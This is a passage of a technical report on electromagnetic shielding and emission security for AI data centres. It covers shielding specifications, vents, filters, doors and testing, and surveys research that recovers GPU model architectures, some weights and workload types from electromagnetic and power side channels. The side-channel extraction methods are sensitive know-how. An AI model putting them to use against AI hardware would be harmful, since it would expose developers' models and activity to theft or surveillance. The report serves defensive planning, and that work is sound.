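The longest dimension of a gap determines how much it leaks. For a gap of length d and a signal of wavelength λ, Gabrielson gives the loss as 20 × log₁₀(λ/2d). A 15 cm crack therefore doesn't weaken a 1 GHz signal at all, even if it is too narrow to see through. A 1.5 cm crack weakens a 1 GHz signal by 20 dB but doesn't weaken a 10 GHz signal. Bolts in a panelled room are typically a few centimetres apart, so a slightly loose seam between two bolts can act as an antenna at these frequencies.

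According to the Navy handbook, the door limits a room's performance most, followed by bolted seams, then metal pipes and wires, then air ducts and drains. Cracked welds, corrosion, and stray screws and nails also reduce performance.

### What NSA requires

NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), which builders usually call 94-106, is the main American specification for high-performance rooms. It replaced a 1964 specification, 65-6, and kept the same test frequencies. The Navy handbook gives the magnetic requirement in 65-6 as 20 dB at 1 kHz, rising to 90 dB at 100 kHz. On a logarithmic frequency scale, a straight line through those two points reaches 60 dB at 14 kHz and 100 dB at 200 kHz. These are also the default values in NAVFAC's guide specification *Radio Frequency Shielded Enclosures, Welded Type* (2011, last changed in 2022), so the magnetic requirement has probably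 stayed the same since 65-6. For electric fields and plane waves, the usual figure is 100 dB, up to 10 GHz.

The table compares these requirements with Gabrielson's figures for a foil room. The magnetic values at 10 kHz and 1 MHz come from the straight line, capped at 100 dB.

| Field | Frequency | NSA requirement | Foil room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic | 10 kHz | 55 dB | 28 dB |
| Magnetic | 100 kHz | 90 dB | 50 dB |
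| Magnetic | 1 MHz | 100 dB | 55 dB |
| Electric | 1 MHz | 100 dB | 113 dB |
| Electric | 10 MHz | 100 dB | 97 dB |
| Plane wave | 400 MHz | 100 dB | 90 dB |
| Plane wave | 1 GHz | 100 dB | 72 dB |
| Plane wave | 10 GHz | 100 dB | 66 dB |

The foil blocks electric fields well but falls far short against magnetic fields and at the highest frequencies. Solid metal walls do better, especially in two layers. Against a 15 kHz magnetic field, Gabrielson lists 48 dB for a single wall, which is below the NSA line's requirement of about 61 dB. A double wall provides 68 dB, or 84 dB if the two layers are electrically isolated from each other.

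*EMP and TEMPEST Protection Concepts*, a chapter of the US Army Corps of Engineers' pamphlet *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) and Tempest Protection for Facilities* (1990), assigns 50 dB to TEMPEST shielding. It reserves 100 dB for buildings that must survive the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion.

Kuhn's calculation helps explain the wide range. A device that emits as much as the civil interference limit allows needs about 60 dB of shielding against an eavesdropper 30 m away. An eavesdropper 1 m away receives roughly 30 dB more, so the requirement rises to 90 dB. The displays that Kuhn eavesdropped on emitted much less, and by the same reasoning would need only 45 to 59 dB at 1 m. So 50 dB may be enough for ordinary office equipment, while 100 dB covers the noisiest permitted device with an eavesdropper 1 m away and leaves about 10 dB for wear.

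### The foil wall in ICD 705

The construction rules for an American SCIF are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), which implement Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705. The SCIF doesn't have to meet 94-106. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, an article in the trade publication *In Compliance Magazine*, criticizes project documents for often citing both sets of rules as if they were interchangeable.

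ICD 705 sets no attenuation figure. If the CTTA decides a SCIF needs a radio barrier, builders put foil between two layers of drywall and fold it 15 to 20 cm onto the floor and ceiling. The standard details leave the rest of the floor and ceiling bare and include no shielded door, filters or treated vents. Screws for the second layer of drywall go through the foil. Even in a laboratory test of a small, perfect sample, the specified foil can't provide 100 dB of attenuation above about 1.5 GHz.

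In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* compares measurements from two finished or nearly finished facilities. One met 94-106. The other had ICD 705 foil walls with many improvements, including shielded doors, filters, treated vents and a shielded floor and ceiling. The foil facility's attenuation was at least 55 dB lower on average, and as much as 80 dB lower at worst. Its windows account for some of the gap, but workers hadn't yet installed the final drywall, whose screws would probably have reduced attenuation further. The comparison isn't exact, because the measurements at the two facilities used slightly different frequencies.

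However, the foil facility's contract required only 10 to 30 dB. That may be enough on a site with plenty of guarded ground, since even 20 dB can move a room into a better zone. It is a mistake to order a foil wall and write 100 dB into the contract. The magazine advises designers to settle the requirement with the CTTA before asking for bids.

### Air vents, pipes and fibre

A shielded room needs air, and an open duct would let signals out. A duct 30 cm wide carries any signal above about 500 MHz. Builders therefore fill the opening with a metal honeycomb, which splits it into many narrow tubes.

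This works because a wave can travel down a metal tube only if it fits across it. In a round tube of diameter d, the longest wavelength that fits is 1.706 × d. (The number is π divided by 1.841, the point where the curve describing the wave's pattern across the tube, a Bessel function, first peaks.) Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, so for d in centimetres the lowest frequency that can get through, the cutoff frequency, is:

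f_c = 30 / (1.706 × d) = 17.6/d GHz

Below the cutoff, the wave fades exponentially along the tube. At frequencies well below it, the field falls by a factor of e^(2 × 1.841), or about 40, over each diameter of length. That is 32 dB. The loss shrinks as the frequency approaches the cutoff, so for a tube of length L the full formula is:

Loss = 32 × (L/d) × √(1 − (f/f_c)²) dB

A cell 3 mm across has a cutoff of 17.6/0.3, or about 59 GHz. At 10 GHz the square root is 0.985, so the cell attenuates the signal by 31.5 dB per diameter of depth. For 100 dB, it must be 3.2 diameters deep, a little under 1 cm. The next table repeats this calculation for wider tubes.

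| Diameter | Cutoff frequency | Length for 100 dB at 10 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mm | 59 GHz | 10 mm |
| 6.35 mm | 28 GHz | 21 mm |
| 12.7 mm | 14 GHz | 57 mm |
| 20 mm | 8.8 GHz | No length is enough |

According to the Navy handbook, honeycomb vents are typically 25 mm deep, with cells of 6.3 mm or less. The formula gives about 119 dB for the widest of these. With 3 mm cells, the same depth would in theory provide over 260 dB, so the joint between the vent and the wall would leak far more than the honeycomb. The handbook therefore tells designers to specify honeycomb soldered into a frame and to forbid conductive gaskets, which corrode. The cells also resist airflow, which the designer has to allow for when choosing fans. NAVFAC limits the pressure drop to 5 pascals at an air speed of 3 metres a second.

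The same rule applies to pipes. For protection up to 10 GHz, a pipe with a bore of more than 12.7 mm may need a honeycomb insert where it passes through the wall. The formulas apply to air-filled tubes. Water lowers the cutoff frequency to roughly a ninth, so a pipe full of water needs a separate calculation.

A pipe can also act as a fortuitous conductor, because any leak in the shield creates small voltages on the room's outer surface, which drive currents along any attached metal. Navy rules require the pipe's non-conductive section to be at least 15 cm long and to start within 5 cm of the shield. Such breaks can conflict with protection against a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, so in buildings that need both, the Corps of Engineers advises against them where they would make the pulse more dangerous.

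Optical fibre leaves the room through a narrow metal tube of the same kind. A bore of 6.35 mm and a length of 21 mm would be just enough for 100 dB of attenuation in air, but some extra length is sensible because glass and plastic lower the cutoff frequency slightly. A steel strength member is as harmful here as in a cable tray, because a wire inside the tube turns it into a coaxial cable, which has no cutoff frequency.

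### Power and signal filters

Every wire that enters the room needs a filter or isolator. NSA requires power-line filters to provide at least 100 dB of loss from 1 kHz to 10 GHz. The neutral wire needs a filter as well as the live wires, because a red signal can leave on any of them.

A filter rated at 100 dB may provide much less attenuation in use. The standard factory test connects it to equipment with an impedance of 50 ohms, while a real power supply usually has a far lower impedance at the frequencies that matter. In early Navy measurements on working installations, filters provided 20 to 30 dB less than their rating between 14 kHz and several MHz. Some filters also attenuate poorly in a narrow band where a capacitor resonates with a coil, and a test at a few fixed frequencies can easily miss that band. NSA requires the contractor to run power filters at full load for ten hours before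 testing them, which shows whether they overheat.

Signal filters also have to pass the wanted signal, so the data rate can be at most about a third of the filter's cutoff frequency. In 1988 the Navy's recommended filters handled up to 30,000 pulses a second, which suited teletypewriters and early modems. A modern line with a billion pulses a second would need a cutoff of about 3 GHz. Such a filter would pass nearly everything it was supposed to stop, which is a strong reason to use fibre for data.

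### Doors

Most shielded doors seal with rows of springy beryllium copper fingers, about a tenth of a millimetre thick, that press against the frame and scrape it clean as the door closes. In a knife-edge door, a metal blade slides between the fingers, which makes a longer path for the signal but doesn't always scrape off the dirt. A pneumatic door slides into place, then air pressure, rather than fingers, seals it by pushing its metal faces against the frame. According to the Naval Facilities Engineering Command, this type shields best, but it typically takes seven seconds or more to open.

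NAVFAC requires the latches and hinges of an ordinary latching door to survive 10,000 openings without adjustment or loss of attenuation. Staff who open a door 50 times a day will reach that number in only 200 working days. Doors without latches are quicker to use but may lose attenuation sooner.

*In Compliance Magazine* reports that no shielded door on the market both provides 100 dB of shielding and meets the usual soundproofing requirements for a SCIF. Locks are also a problem, because builders generally have to take apart and modify an approved high-security lock to fit it to a shielded door, which voids the lock's security rating. Builders therefore usually install two doors, one for sound and security and one for radio shielding.

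Large buildings can use a corridor with a shielded door at each end and an interlock that lets only one door open at a time. According to the Corps of Engineers, a long, welded corridor can itself provide up to 40 dB of attenuation, and more at low frequencies. Like a vent cell, the corridor attenuates signals below its cutoff frequency, but a corridor 2.5 m high has a cutoff of only about 60 MHz, so the doors have to provide the protection above that.

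### Building and acceptance testing

A builder can bolt the room together from panels or weld it from steel sheet. Bolted rooms are easier to move. NSA normally wants their bolts on the inside, where staff can retighten them. Welded rooms keep their performance longer, and the Navy prefers them for TEMPEST, but the heat from welding can warp thin floor sheets.

A weld that looks sound can still leak, so builders drive a current through the shield and run a hand-held detector, called a sniffer, along the seams. NAVFAC requires them to repair any spot where the reading jumps by more than 10 dB. They test and repair the seams before painting or fitting wall panels, since repairs are much harder afterwards.

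The sniffer only finds leaks. To measure shielding effectiveness, testers send a signal from one antenna to another and compare its strength with and without the wall between them. For magnetic and electric fields, NSA calls for the antennas to be 61 cm apart, plus the thickness of the wall. For plane waves, the transmitter is at least 6 m from the wall where there is room, and the receiver is at least 5 cm from the wall.

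The other common procedure is IEEE 299, a standard method from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It describes how to measure a room's attenuation but not how much to require, so the contract must specify the amount. The table uses NAVFAC's description of IEEE 299.

| | NSA 94-106 | IEEE 299 |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitter | Inside, if possible | Outside |
| Magnetic tests | 1, 10 and 100 kHz, 1 MHz | 150 kHz |
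| Electric tests | 1, 10 and 100 kHz, 1 and 10 MHz | 200 kHz, 1 and 18 MHz |
| Plane-wave tests | 100 and 400 MHz, 1 and 10 GHz | 400 MHz |

In theory, the transmitter can be on either side of the shield, but reflections inside a metal room create strong and weak spots that can distort a receiver's readings there. The choice of test frequencies matters more than the transmitter's position. A room with a 1.5 cm crack could shield reasonably well at 400 MHz and leak badly at 10 GHz, so a contract that relies on IEEE 299 should list the higher frequencies as well.

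NSA requires tests around the whole door frame and at ducts, filters and any accessible joint, as well as at least one test for every 17 square metres of surface. The lowest result becomes the rating for the entire room, so a room whose walls reach 110 dB is rated at 78 dB if one corner of the door reaches only 78 dB.

Testers also check the ground connection. The resistance between the room and the building must be 1 ohm or less with the ground wire attached, and at least 10 million ohms with it removed. A lower value with the wire removed means that other metal is touching the room, perhaps a pipe without its non-conductive section, and could carry signals away.

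### How a room gets worse

NSA expects a room to keep its attenuation for at least five years with routine maintenance and without anyone retightening the bolts. Army studies cited in the Navy handbook suggest that this is optimistic for bolted rooms, which lost 15 to 20 dB in three years even in ideal laboratory conditions. In damp, salty or dirty surroundings, the handbook considers a loss of 40 dB within a year not unusual, especially around doors. That loss lets an eavesdropper read the same signal from a hundred times as far away.

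A room's shielding deteriorates in several ways at once. The wooden cores of the panels swell in damp air, which crushes their fibres and leaves the joints loose when the wood dries out. Oxide forms between metal surfaces that used to touch. Door fingers break, bend or get dirty. The Army found that wedge and knife-edge doors could lose up to 15 dB of shielding in four months of ordinary use. The Navy handbook recommends monthly maintenance for knife-edge doors, while doors with compressed fingers typically need cleaning and some new fingers about twice a year.

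Later building work is another risk, because electricians, plumbers and air-conditioning contractors hang their equipment from the ceiling on threaded rods, which can mean hundreds of new holes in the shield. A single untreated cable can do more harm than any of these holes.

An owner will not notice any of this without testing, because a leaking room looks and works like a sound one. The most useful retest repeats the acceptance measurements at the same points and frequencies to show what has changed. If only the readings around the door have dropped, the door probably needs new fingers. A new weak spot in the middle of a wall suggests someone has drilled through it. Small holes are easiest to detect at high frequencies, since by Gabrielson's formula a short gap leaks 20 dB more at 10 GHz than at 1 GHz.

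Full tests are expensive and disruptive, so it helps to plan for simpler checks between them. NAVFAC has builders attach permanent test leads to opposite corners of the room for the sniffer. Wire loops under the floor are also useful, because nobody can get beneath it later. But the sniffer isn't a calibrated instrument and can't be used to prove that a room still provides 100 dB.

### What it costs

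The most detailed official cost estimate dates from 1980. The IIT Research Institute's *Cost Assessment for Shielding of C3 Type Facilities*, funded by the Defense Nuclear Agency, priced a welded steel shield for a new single-storey building of 18 by 61 m. The shield and its quality checks came to slightly more than $1 million, or about $310 per square metre of floor, wall and ceiling. General prices in the United States have roughly quadrupled since then. The estimate was for protection against a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, and it excluded the filters and surge arresters in the room where the cables enter.

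The institute meant to compare shields of 30, 60 and 100 dB but ended up with a single design, because welders on a building site couldn't practically join steel thinner than about 3 mm, and steel that thick already absorbs enough for 100 dB. Welding made up most of the cost, so a weaker welded shield would have saved little.

Adding the shield to an existing building cost about 50% more if workers could remove and replace the interior walls, and about twice as much if the walls had to stay. A shield added later may also work less well. *MIL-HDBK-232A*, a US military handbook on installing red and black equipment, says that shielding in new buildings typically reaches 100 dB or more, while shielding added later reaches about 60 dB.

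The institute also priced a version with thinner steel sheets, fixed with nail-gun pins and sealed with sprayed zinc. It came to $525,000, about half the price of the welded version, but nobody had measured how well such a building shielded, and the institute doubted that the zinc seams in the floor would survive heavy loads.

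## What AI accelerators emit and how much it reveals

Whether an AI data centre needs shielding on this scale depends on how much its processors' emissions reveal. The screen experiments are a poor guide because a rack of servers doesn't redraw a picture 60 times a second. Most AI work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of multiplications at once. The most valuable secret is often the neural network itself, which passes its input through a series of layers. Its architecture is the number, type and size of the layers, and its weights are the learned numbers by which the layers multiply their inputs. Inference means running a network after it has been trained.

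Researchers call this kind of eavesdropping a side-channel attack. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) lists electromagnetic emissions alongside leaks through power use, timing, memory and caches.

### Recovering weights

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked two GPUs under very different conditions. The first was on the exposed silicon of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for devices such as robots. They held a probe at the chip while it ran a two-layer network, and tried to recover the 288 weights in the first layer. An attacker who knows the input can try all 256 possible values of each weight, predict the chip's power use for each value, and see which prediction best fits the measurements.

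They recovered all 288. The paper gives the average number of measurements as 100,000 in one place and 300,000 in another. Both figures are well below the millions needed for *BarraCUDA* (2023), an earlier attack by several of the same researchers. But in the new attack they also chose the network's inputs, setting most to zero so that one weight at a time affected the result. An attacker who can hold a probe against a running chip probably has easier ways to steal a model.

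The second target was an RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The team placed the antenna 25 cm away, or 1 m away behind glass. At 1 m, they took 2 million measurements and tried to identify three weights, assuming for each that they already knew seven neighbouring ones. That left 5,106 possible values for each weight. The correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third.

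The leak is almost certainly real, since a correct value would land in the top twelve by luck only about once in 425 tries, but it is far from enough to steal the model. Without knowing the seven neighbours, an attacker might have to test about 18 trillion combinations for each weight, and would also need more control over the model's inputs than a language model normally allows. Horvath and colleagues call exploiting the leak at this range "not yet practical".

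Other information was much easier to get. A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes one pass through the network. The passes showed up one after another in the signal, so an eavesdropper could count them. The signal also showed that larger batches of requests took longer.

### Reading the architecture from across a room

A neural network's architecture leaks more readily than its weights because each type of layer produces a distinct pattern of GPU activity that lasts long enough to detect. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) recovered network structures with a $3 magnetic sensor placed a few millimetres from a GPU's power cable.

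A year later, in *Graphics Peeping Unit*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues picked up a GPU's emissions from across a room. They found that the GPU's memory clock gives off a strong signal that changes as the chip speeds up and slows down. From 6 m away, they could tell which of 50 websites a computer was opening with 93% accuracy for one GPU. A plaster wall weakened the signal by at most 1.3 dB and a concrete one by at most 8.6 dB. Even with an all-metal computer case, they could detect the signal from 3 m or more in many directions.

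*CLAIRVOYANCE* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) inferred the structure of neural networks from the radio signal of a GPU's memory clock. The signal's strength varies as the GPU reads and writes data, much like an AM broadcast. The team recorded an RTX 2080 running two image-recognition networks from 2 m away, in the open and through a 16 cm drywall partition. They identified the main layers by eye in the recorded signal, and the length of each segment indicated the layer's settings. In one case, doubling the number of filters in a layer from 32 to 64 nearly doubled its running time. The method couldn't recover weights, and it failed when the input images were very small.

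In a February 2026 paper, *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues used a neural network instead of the human eye to interpret the signal. They tested it on five consumer GPUs and 260 architectures that it hadn't seen. From 1 m away, it assigned 97.6% of the signal to the correct type of layer and got 94.0% of the layers' settings right. At 5 m, in tests on one of the GPUs, accuracy was still about 87% for layers and 82% for settings, but at 7 m the figure for layers fell to 42%. Accuracy also fell to about 70% when the team trained the system on one generation of GPU and tested it on another.

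Knowing a model's architecture helps an attacker fool it. Xiao and colleagues trained stand-in networks with the recovered architectures and used them to design misleading images. On one standard image set, these images fooled the real networks about 54% of the time, compared with 31% for images designed using a mixture of common architectures.

### Measurements on data-centre chips

These were all small or consumer GPUs. The evidence for data-centre chips comes from power measurements. *Energon* (2025) found that server GPUs draw power in distinct patterns when they run language models of different sizes.

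In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 to test whether an inspector could check what a chip was doing without trusting its owner. From five seconds of signal, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training was recognizable because each step ends with a weight update, which changes the chip's power draw. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kHz.

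Picking up the signals with a probe on the cable is much easier than with an antenna outside the building, and signals this slow radiate poorly from short wires. They could still travel along power lines. The table compares the main experiments.

| Study | Processor and distance | Model | Measurements | What the researchers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath and colleagues, near | Jetson Orin Nano, probe at the chip | Two layers | 100,000 or 300,000 on average | All 288 weights of one layer |
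| Horvath and colleagues, far | RTX 4090, 1 m | About 1 billion weights | 2 million | One weight of the three tested, with seven neighbours known |
| Liang and colleagues | RTX 2080, 2 m | 16 and 18 main layers | Recordings read by eye | Most of the architecture |
| Xiao and colleagues | Five consumer GPUs, up to 6 m | 2 to 152 layers | 0.12 seconds of signal on average | Most of the architecture |
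| Gargiulo and Kulp | H200, probe on the power cable | 4 to 21 billion weights | 930 recordings of 5 seconds | Type of workload |

None of the experiments recovered all the weights of a large model.

### Three targets of very different sizes

An eavesdropper at a data centre might want the weights, a cryptographic key, or facts about the model and the work it is doing. These contain vastly different amounts of information. As an illustration, suppose the eavesdropper could extract 1,000 bits a second, a rate that nobody in these studies came close to achieving for weights.

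| Target | Information | Time at 1,000 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights of 8 bits each | 8 trillion bits | About 250 years |
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 0.3 seconds |
| The order of layers in a 100-layer network with five layer types | 232 bits | 0.2 seconds |
| Whether a chip is training, running inference or doing something else | 1.6 bits | 0.002 seconds |

The weights have one weakness that the table leaves out. They stay the same for months, and the model uses them for every token, so a patient eavesdropper gets many chances to average out the noise. A thief may not need all of them either. Many developers take a model whose weights are public and adjust it with a method called low-rank adaptation, which adds or changes only a small number of weights. But the experiment at 1 m struggled to identify even single weights under favourable assumptions. For the full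 weights of a large model, copying the file is a far more plausible theft. (Malicious software that makes a machine signal on purpose is a separate threat.)

A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs only a 256-bit key to read it. The Congressional Research Service memo released by the Office of Senator Ron Wyden quotes an older federal standard that lists cryptographic keys as a target. Some experiments support the concern, including the one in which researchers extracted secrets from the encryption accelerator from 5 m away. Zhan and colleagues also describe attacks on chips that combine digital circuits with a radio transmitter, which can broadcast traces of the chip's calculations. None of this shows that anyone can read a key from an AI server at a distance. A key is also difficult to recover if the server uses it only briefly, because the eavesdropper has little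 signal to average.

Facts about the workload are the easiest to get, and an owner can't encrypt them. A rival government might want to know when a company starts a large training run, how long it lasts, or how heavily customers use a model, and it wouldn't need to recover any data to find out. Passive emanations therefore matter most for keys and facts about the model or workload.

### Do many machines hide one another?

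The Congressional Research Service memo also says that cloud computing masks emissions as a side benefit, because so many machines run at the same time. The 1950s ten-teletypewriter rule relied on the same effect on a much smaller scale. The memo cites no measurement, but the best-case masking is easy to calculate.

Suppose N machines emit equally strong signals, stand equally far from the antenna and do unrelated work. Their powers add, so the ratio of one machine's signal to all the others is:

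S/M = −10 × log₁₀(N − 1) dB

With 100 machines, the wanted signal is 20 dB below the combined signal from the others, and with 10,000 it is 40 dB below, which looks like excellent protection.

But averaging 10,000 repetitions of the wanted signal would recover the 40 dB, provided the other machines' signals don't repeat in step with it. At 1 m, Horvath and colleagues averaged 500 recordings for each input, a gain of 27 dB.

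The machines also won't be equally far away, and the nearest one contributes much more than any other. The next table gives calculated estimates for 10,000 equal machines placed 1 m apart. The calculations use the open-air rule and ignore reflections and the racks in between.

| Arrangement | Nearest machine compared with all the others |
|---|---|
| All at the same distance | 40 dB weaker |
| Spread across a hall, nearest 10 m from the antenna | 27 dB weaker |
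| Spread across a hall, nearest 1 m from the antenna | 11 dB weaker |
| In a single row, nearest 1 m from the antenna | 2 dB stronger |

In the single row, the nearest machine's signal is stronger than the other 9,999 combined, and lengthening the row wouldn't change that. Masking therefore works much better if the owner keeps eavesdroppers well away from the walls, and it can't replace inspectable space. A directional antenna weakens masking further by shutting out signals from machines to the sides.

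Differences between clocks also help an eavesdropper tell computers apart. Zhan and colleagues placed two computers with identical GPUs less than 1 m apart, one showing a blinking cursor and the other playing a video, with the antenna 3 m away. They could pick out the first computer by aiming the antenna. When the antenna received both, they could still separate the signals completely because the two clocks differed by about 6 parts per million.

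Two machines are much easier to tell apart than 10,000, whose clock frequencies would be closely spaced. Suppose 10,000 clocks near 2 GHz were spread evenly over a range of 100 parts per million, or 200 kHz. A receiver with a bandwidth of 100 Hz would pick up about five machines at once, each only 6 dB below the others combined, but it could not follow changes much faster than a hundredth of a second. Following the individual layers of a network might take 10 kHz, and the receiver would then pick up about 500 machines, each 27 dB below the others combined. By this estimate, clock differences would reveal the rough timing of one machine's work but would help much less with its details.

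The weakest part of the masking argument is its assumption that the machines do unrelated work. Training a large model usually spreads one job over thousands of GPUs, which compute a step, exchange results and start the next step together, so their slow rises and falls in power coincide. On a shared power line, 10,000 equal, synchronized swings add up to 10,000 times the swing of one machine, whereas unrelated swings would add up to only about 100 times. The additional machines would therefore make the training run easier to detect. NSA's requirement for power-line filters starts at 1 kHz, so a filter that meets it could still let through a rhythm of about one step per second.

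The memo's claim is therefore reasonable when applied to the detailed calculations of one machine, observed from well outside the building, but probably wrong when applied to whether the whole cluster is training.

None of these studies tested either conclusion on a full rack or hall. Xiao and colleagues left systems with several GPUs to future work, and Gargiulo and Kulp measured a single card. Results from gaming GPUs may also overstate the radiation from data-centre chips. An H200 has its memory inside the chip package, where the wires are much shorter, and a metal server case blocks some of what escapes. But a hall has long power cables and pipes that a desktop computer doesn't. An owner could measure the combined effect by starting and stopping a training job on a known schedule and checking whether a receiver at the fence, or a probe on the incoming power line, picks up the same schedule.

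## Applying the standards to a large AI data centre

American TEMPEST rules protect classified information, and a company's model weights normally aren't classified. A company that wants similar protection for an AI data centre therefore has to borrow rules written for government sites, and several groups have begun to work out which ones.

### The SL5 draft

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most specific proposal so far. SL5, or Security Level 5, is the top of a scale that the American research institute RAND published in 2024. AI systems at this level could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, equivalent to a thousand experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The proposal is version 0.1, dated March 2026, and comes from a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by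 2028 or 2029.

The draft places all protected systems in Red Zones, the areas where protected information may be processed or stored. Within these zones, Weight Enclaves hold the systems that work directly on the weights, including those for training and inference. The table lists the requirements that concern emanations.

| Part of the site | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Red Zone structure | ICD 705 construction, with continuous walls, floor and ceiling |
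| Red Zone emissions | Radio shielding and dedicated power conditioning, "per NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92" |
| Equipment in Red Zones | Wired connections only |
| Racks that process protected models | Shielding to NSA 94-106 |
| Weight Enclave cables that leave the Red Zone | A protected distribution system, even if the traffic is encrypted |

The reference to TEMPEST/1-92 is a problem because that document is a laboratory test for equipment, not a building rule. It covers placing an antenna 1 m from a computer, but not how to shield a hall or filter its power supply. The American rules for buildings are in CNSS instruction 7000, TEMPEST/2-92 and TEMPEST/1-13. A company without the censored limits also couldn't use TEMPEST/1-92 alone to find out whether its servers pass.

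The term "Red Zone" can also mislead, because it describes the information in a room, whereas a NATO or German zone describes how much a signal weakens before it reaches the boundary. A Red Zone could therefore be in German Zone 0 or Zone 3. Thiergart and colleagues do not settle the TEMPEST zone classification, how to isolate shared power and cooling, or whether racks need the full 94-106 specification or something weaker. The version of the SL5 Task Force's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* updated on 4 June 2026 still refers to 1-92, and the Task Force's *Open Questions* page still lists the zone classification and rack attenuation.

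It is also unclear who would check the result. Under the draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility, and Thiergart and colleagues themselves question how much assurance this provides. A government site would have a CTTA, who can consult the secret rules, but a company that certified its own emissions would have to work without them. As a partial remedy, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay on a national programme to reach that level, suggests that the government license or release emission-control technology and set up testbeds where engineers could look for side channels in AI hardware.

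More detailed rules may follow. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop on AI data centre security includes a task force talk on "AI705", an adaptation of ICD 705 that covers emanation protection.

### Official drafts and gap analyses

Most other work on AI data centre security has much less on emanations. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), NIST's draft SP 800-239, does not discuss them. It mentions side-channel attacks between customers who share hardware, but not interception by a receiver outside the building, partly because it leaves the building, power and cooling to a parallel project.

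*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, finds that current data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient emanation controls outside classified settings. APC Technology Group, a British vendor with an interest in finding such gaps, reports similar ones in European guidance. According to its *Electromagnetic security a critical requirement for modern data centres*, the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive doesn't specifically mention radio shielding, and guidance from Britain's NCSC sets no performance criteria for emission security.

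The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* lists side-channel attacks among the techniques defenders neglect. It says that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against them, and that secret chip designs make this hard for independent researchers to check. Most of the published experiments used consumer GPUs, which supports the point about secrecy.

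RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites that run trained models, with one-way data links and mathematically verified components. Its public summary doesn't mention emanations. One-way links and the SL5 draft's cap on the data rate out of a Weight Enclave control the intended paths for data, but they don't stop a signal from leaving through a water pipe.

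### An example site, with distance alone

This example assumes a site with 100 MW of computing equipment in a hall 100 m long, 60 m wide and 8 m high, with 300 m of controlled land on every side. If each rack draws 125 kW, the site has 800 racks. With 72 processors per rack, as in a current Nvidia design, that makes 57,600 processors.

The owner could rely on the surrounding land and add no shielding. In open air, a signal is about 50 dB weaker at 300 m than at 1 m. Under the German rules, the hall is in Zone 2. The owner would need Zone 2 devices if it treated the weights like Secret information, but Zone 3 devices would be enough if it treated them like Confidential information, and many unmodified commercial products already meet the Zone 3 standard. Under the American grid, the hall is in Facility Zone C, where even untested equipment carries no hazard warning. The Congressional Research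 Service memo also lists a distance of many hundreds of feet as a countermeasure, and 300 m is nearly 1,000 feet.

Kuhn's calculation is less reassuring. An eavesdropper at 300 m receives 20 dB less than at the 30 m he assumed, but a device emitting at the household interference limit would still be 41 dB too strong. The limit for industrial equipment, which applies to many servers, is 10 dB looser, so a server emitting at that limit would be 51 dB too strong. At 300 m, the displays that Kuhn read clearly would be at most 9 dB above his threshold, and the weakest would be 5 dB below it.

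Processors are also harder to read than displays. Xiao and colleagues' method was already unreliable at 7 m, and at 300 m the signal would be another 33 dB weaker. A more sensitive receiver could make up some of the difference, but eavesdropping on one processor's detailed work from the fence looks very difficult.

Buying more land is an expensive way to gain a few decibels. To reach German Zone 3, the owner would need over 1,000 m of land on every side, or about 350 hectares instead of 38. Shielding of 10.5 dB would have the same effect on radio signals. The same distance is also needed above the building, and a private owner may have no authority to stop a drone 100 m above the roof, where the signal is almost 10 dB stronger than at the fence.

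Despite these limits, relying on distance is normal practice. According to a 2023 article in Power Systems Design by a director of a filter manufacturer, most red areas are in ordinary buildings, where physical security keeps eavesdroppers away. The bigger weakness for an AI data centre is that distance gives little protection against signals carried by power lines and pipes, or against a receiver hidden in the hall.

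### A shielded hall

A metal shell around the whole hall, including the floor and roof, would have a surface of about 14,600 square metres. In welded steel, it would cost roughly $18 million, based on the IIT Research Institute's 1980 estimate multiplied by four for inflation. That excludes power filters and the special fittings for cooling. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes a price of $4 million per rack, or $3.2 billion for this site, so the steel would add less than 1% to the cost.

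The shielding the hall needs depends on the threat. The foil walls in ICD 705 could supply the 10.5 dB for Zone 3 if the builder also covered the floor and roof and treated the openings. About 51 dB would be enough for the worst permitted server in Kuhn's calculation. A hall that met 94-106 would provide 100 dB, which multiplies the equivalent distance by 100,000, from 300 m to 30,000 km. That is far more than is needed against an eavesdropper at the fence, though some of it would be lost as the doors and seams wore out.

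The size of the shell makes it harder to test. NSA requires at least one test for every 17 square metres, or about 860 for this hall, plus more at the doors, ducts, filters and joints. A single bad seam could lower the rating of the whole hall.

### Filtering 100 MW

A shielded hall also needs a filter on every power wire. In a three-phase supply, which has three live wires, the current in each phase is:

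I = P / (√3 × V)

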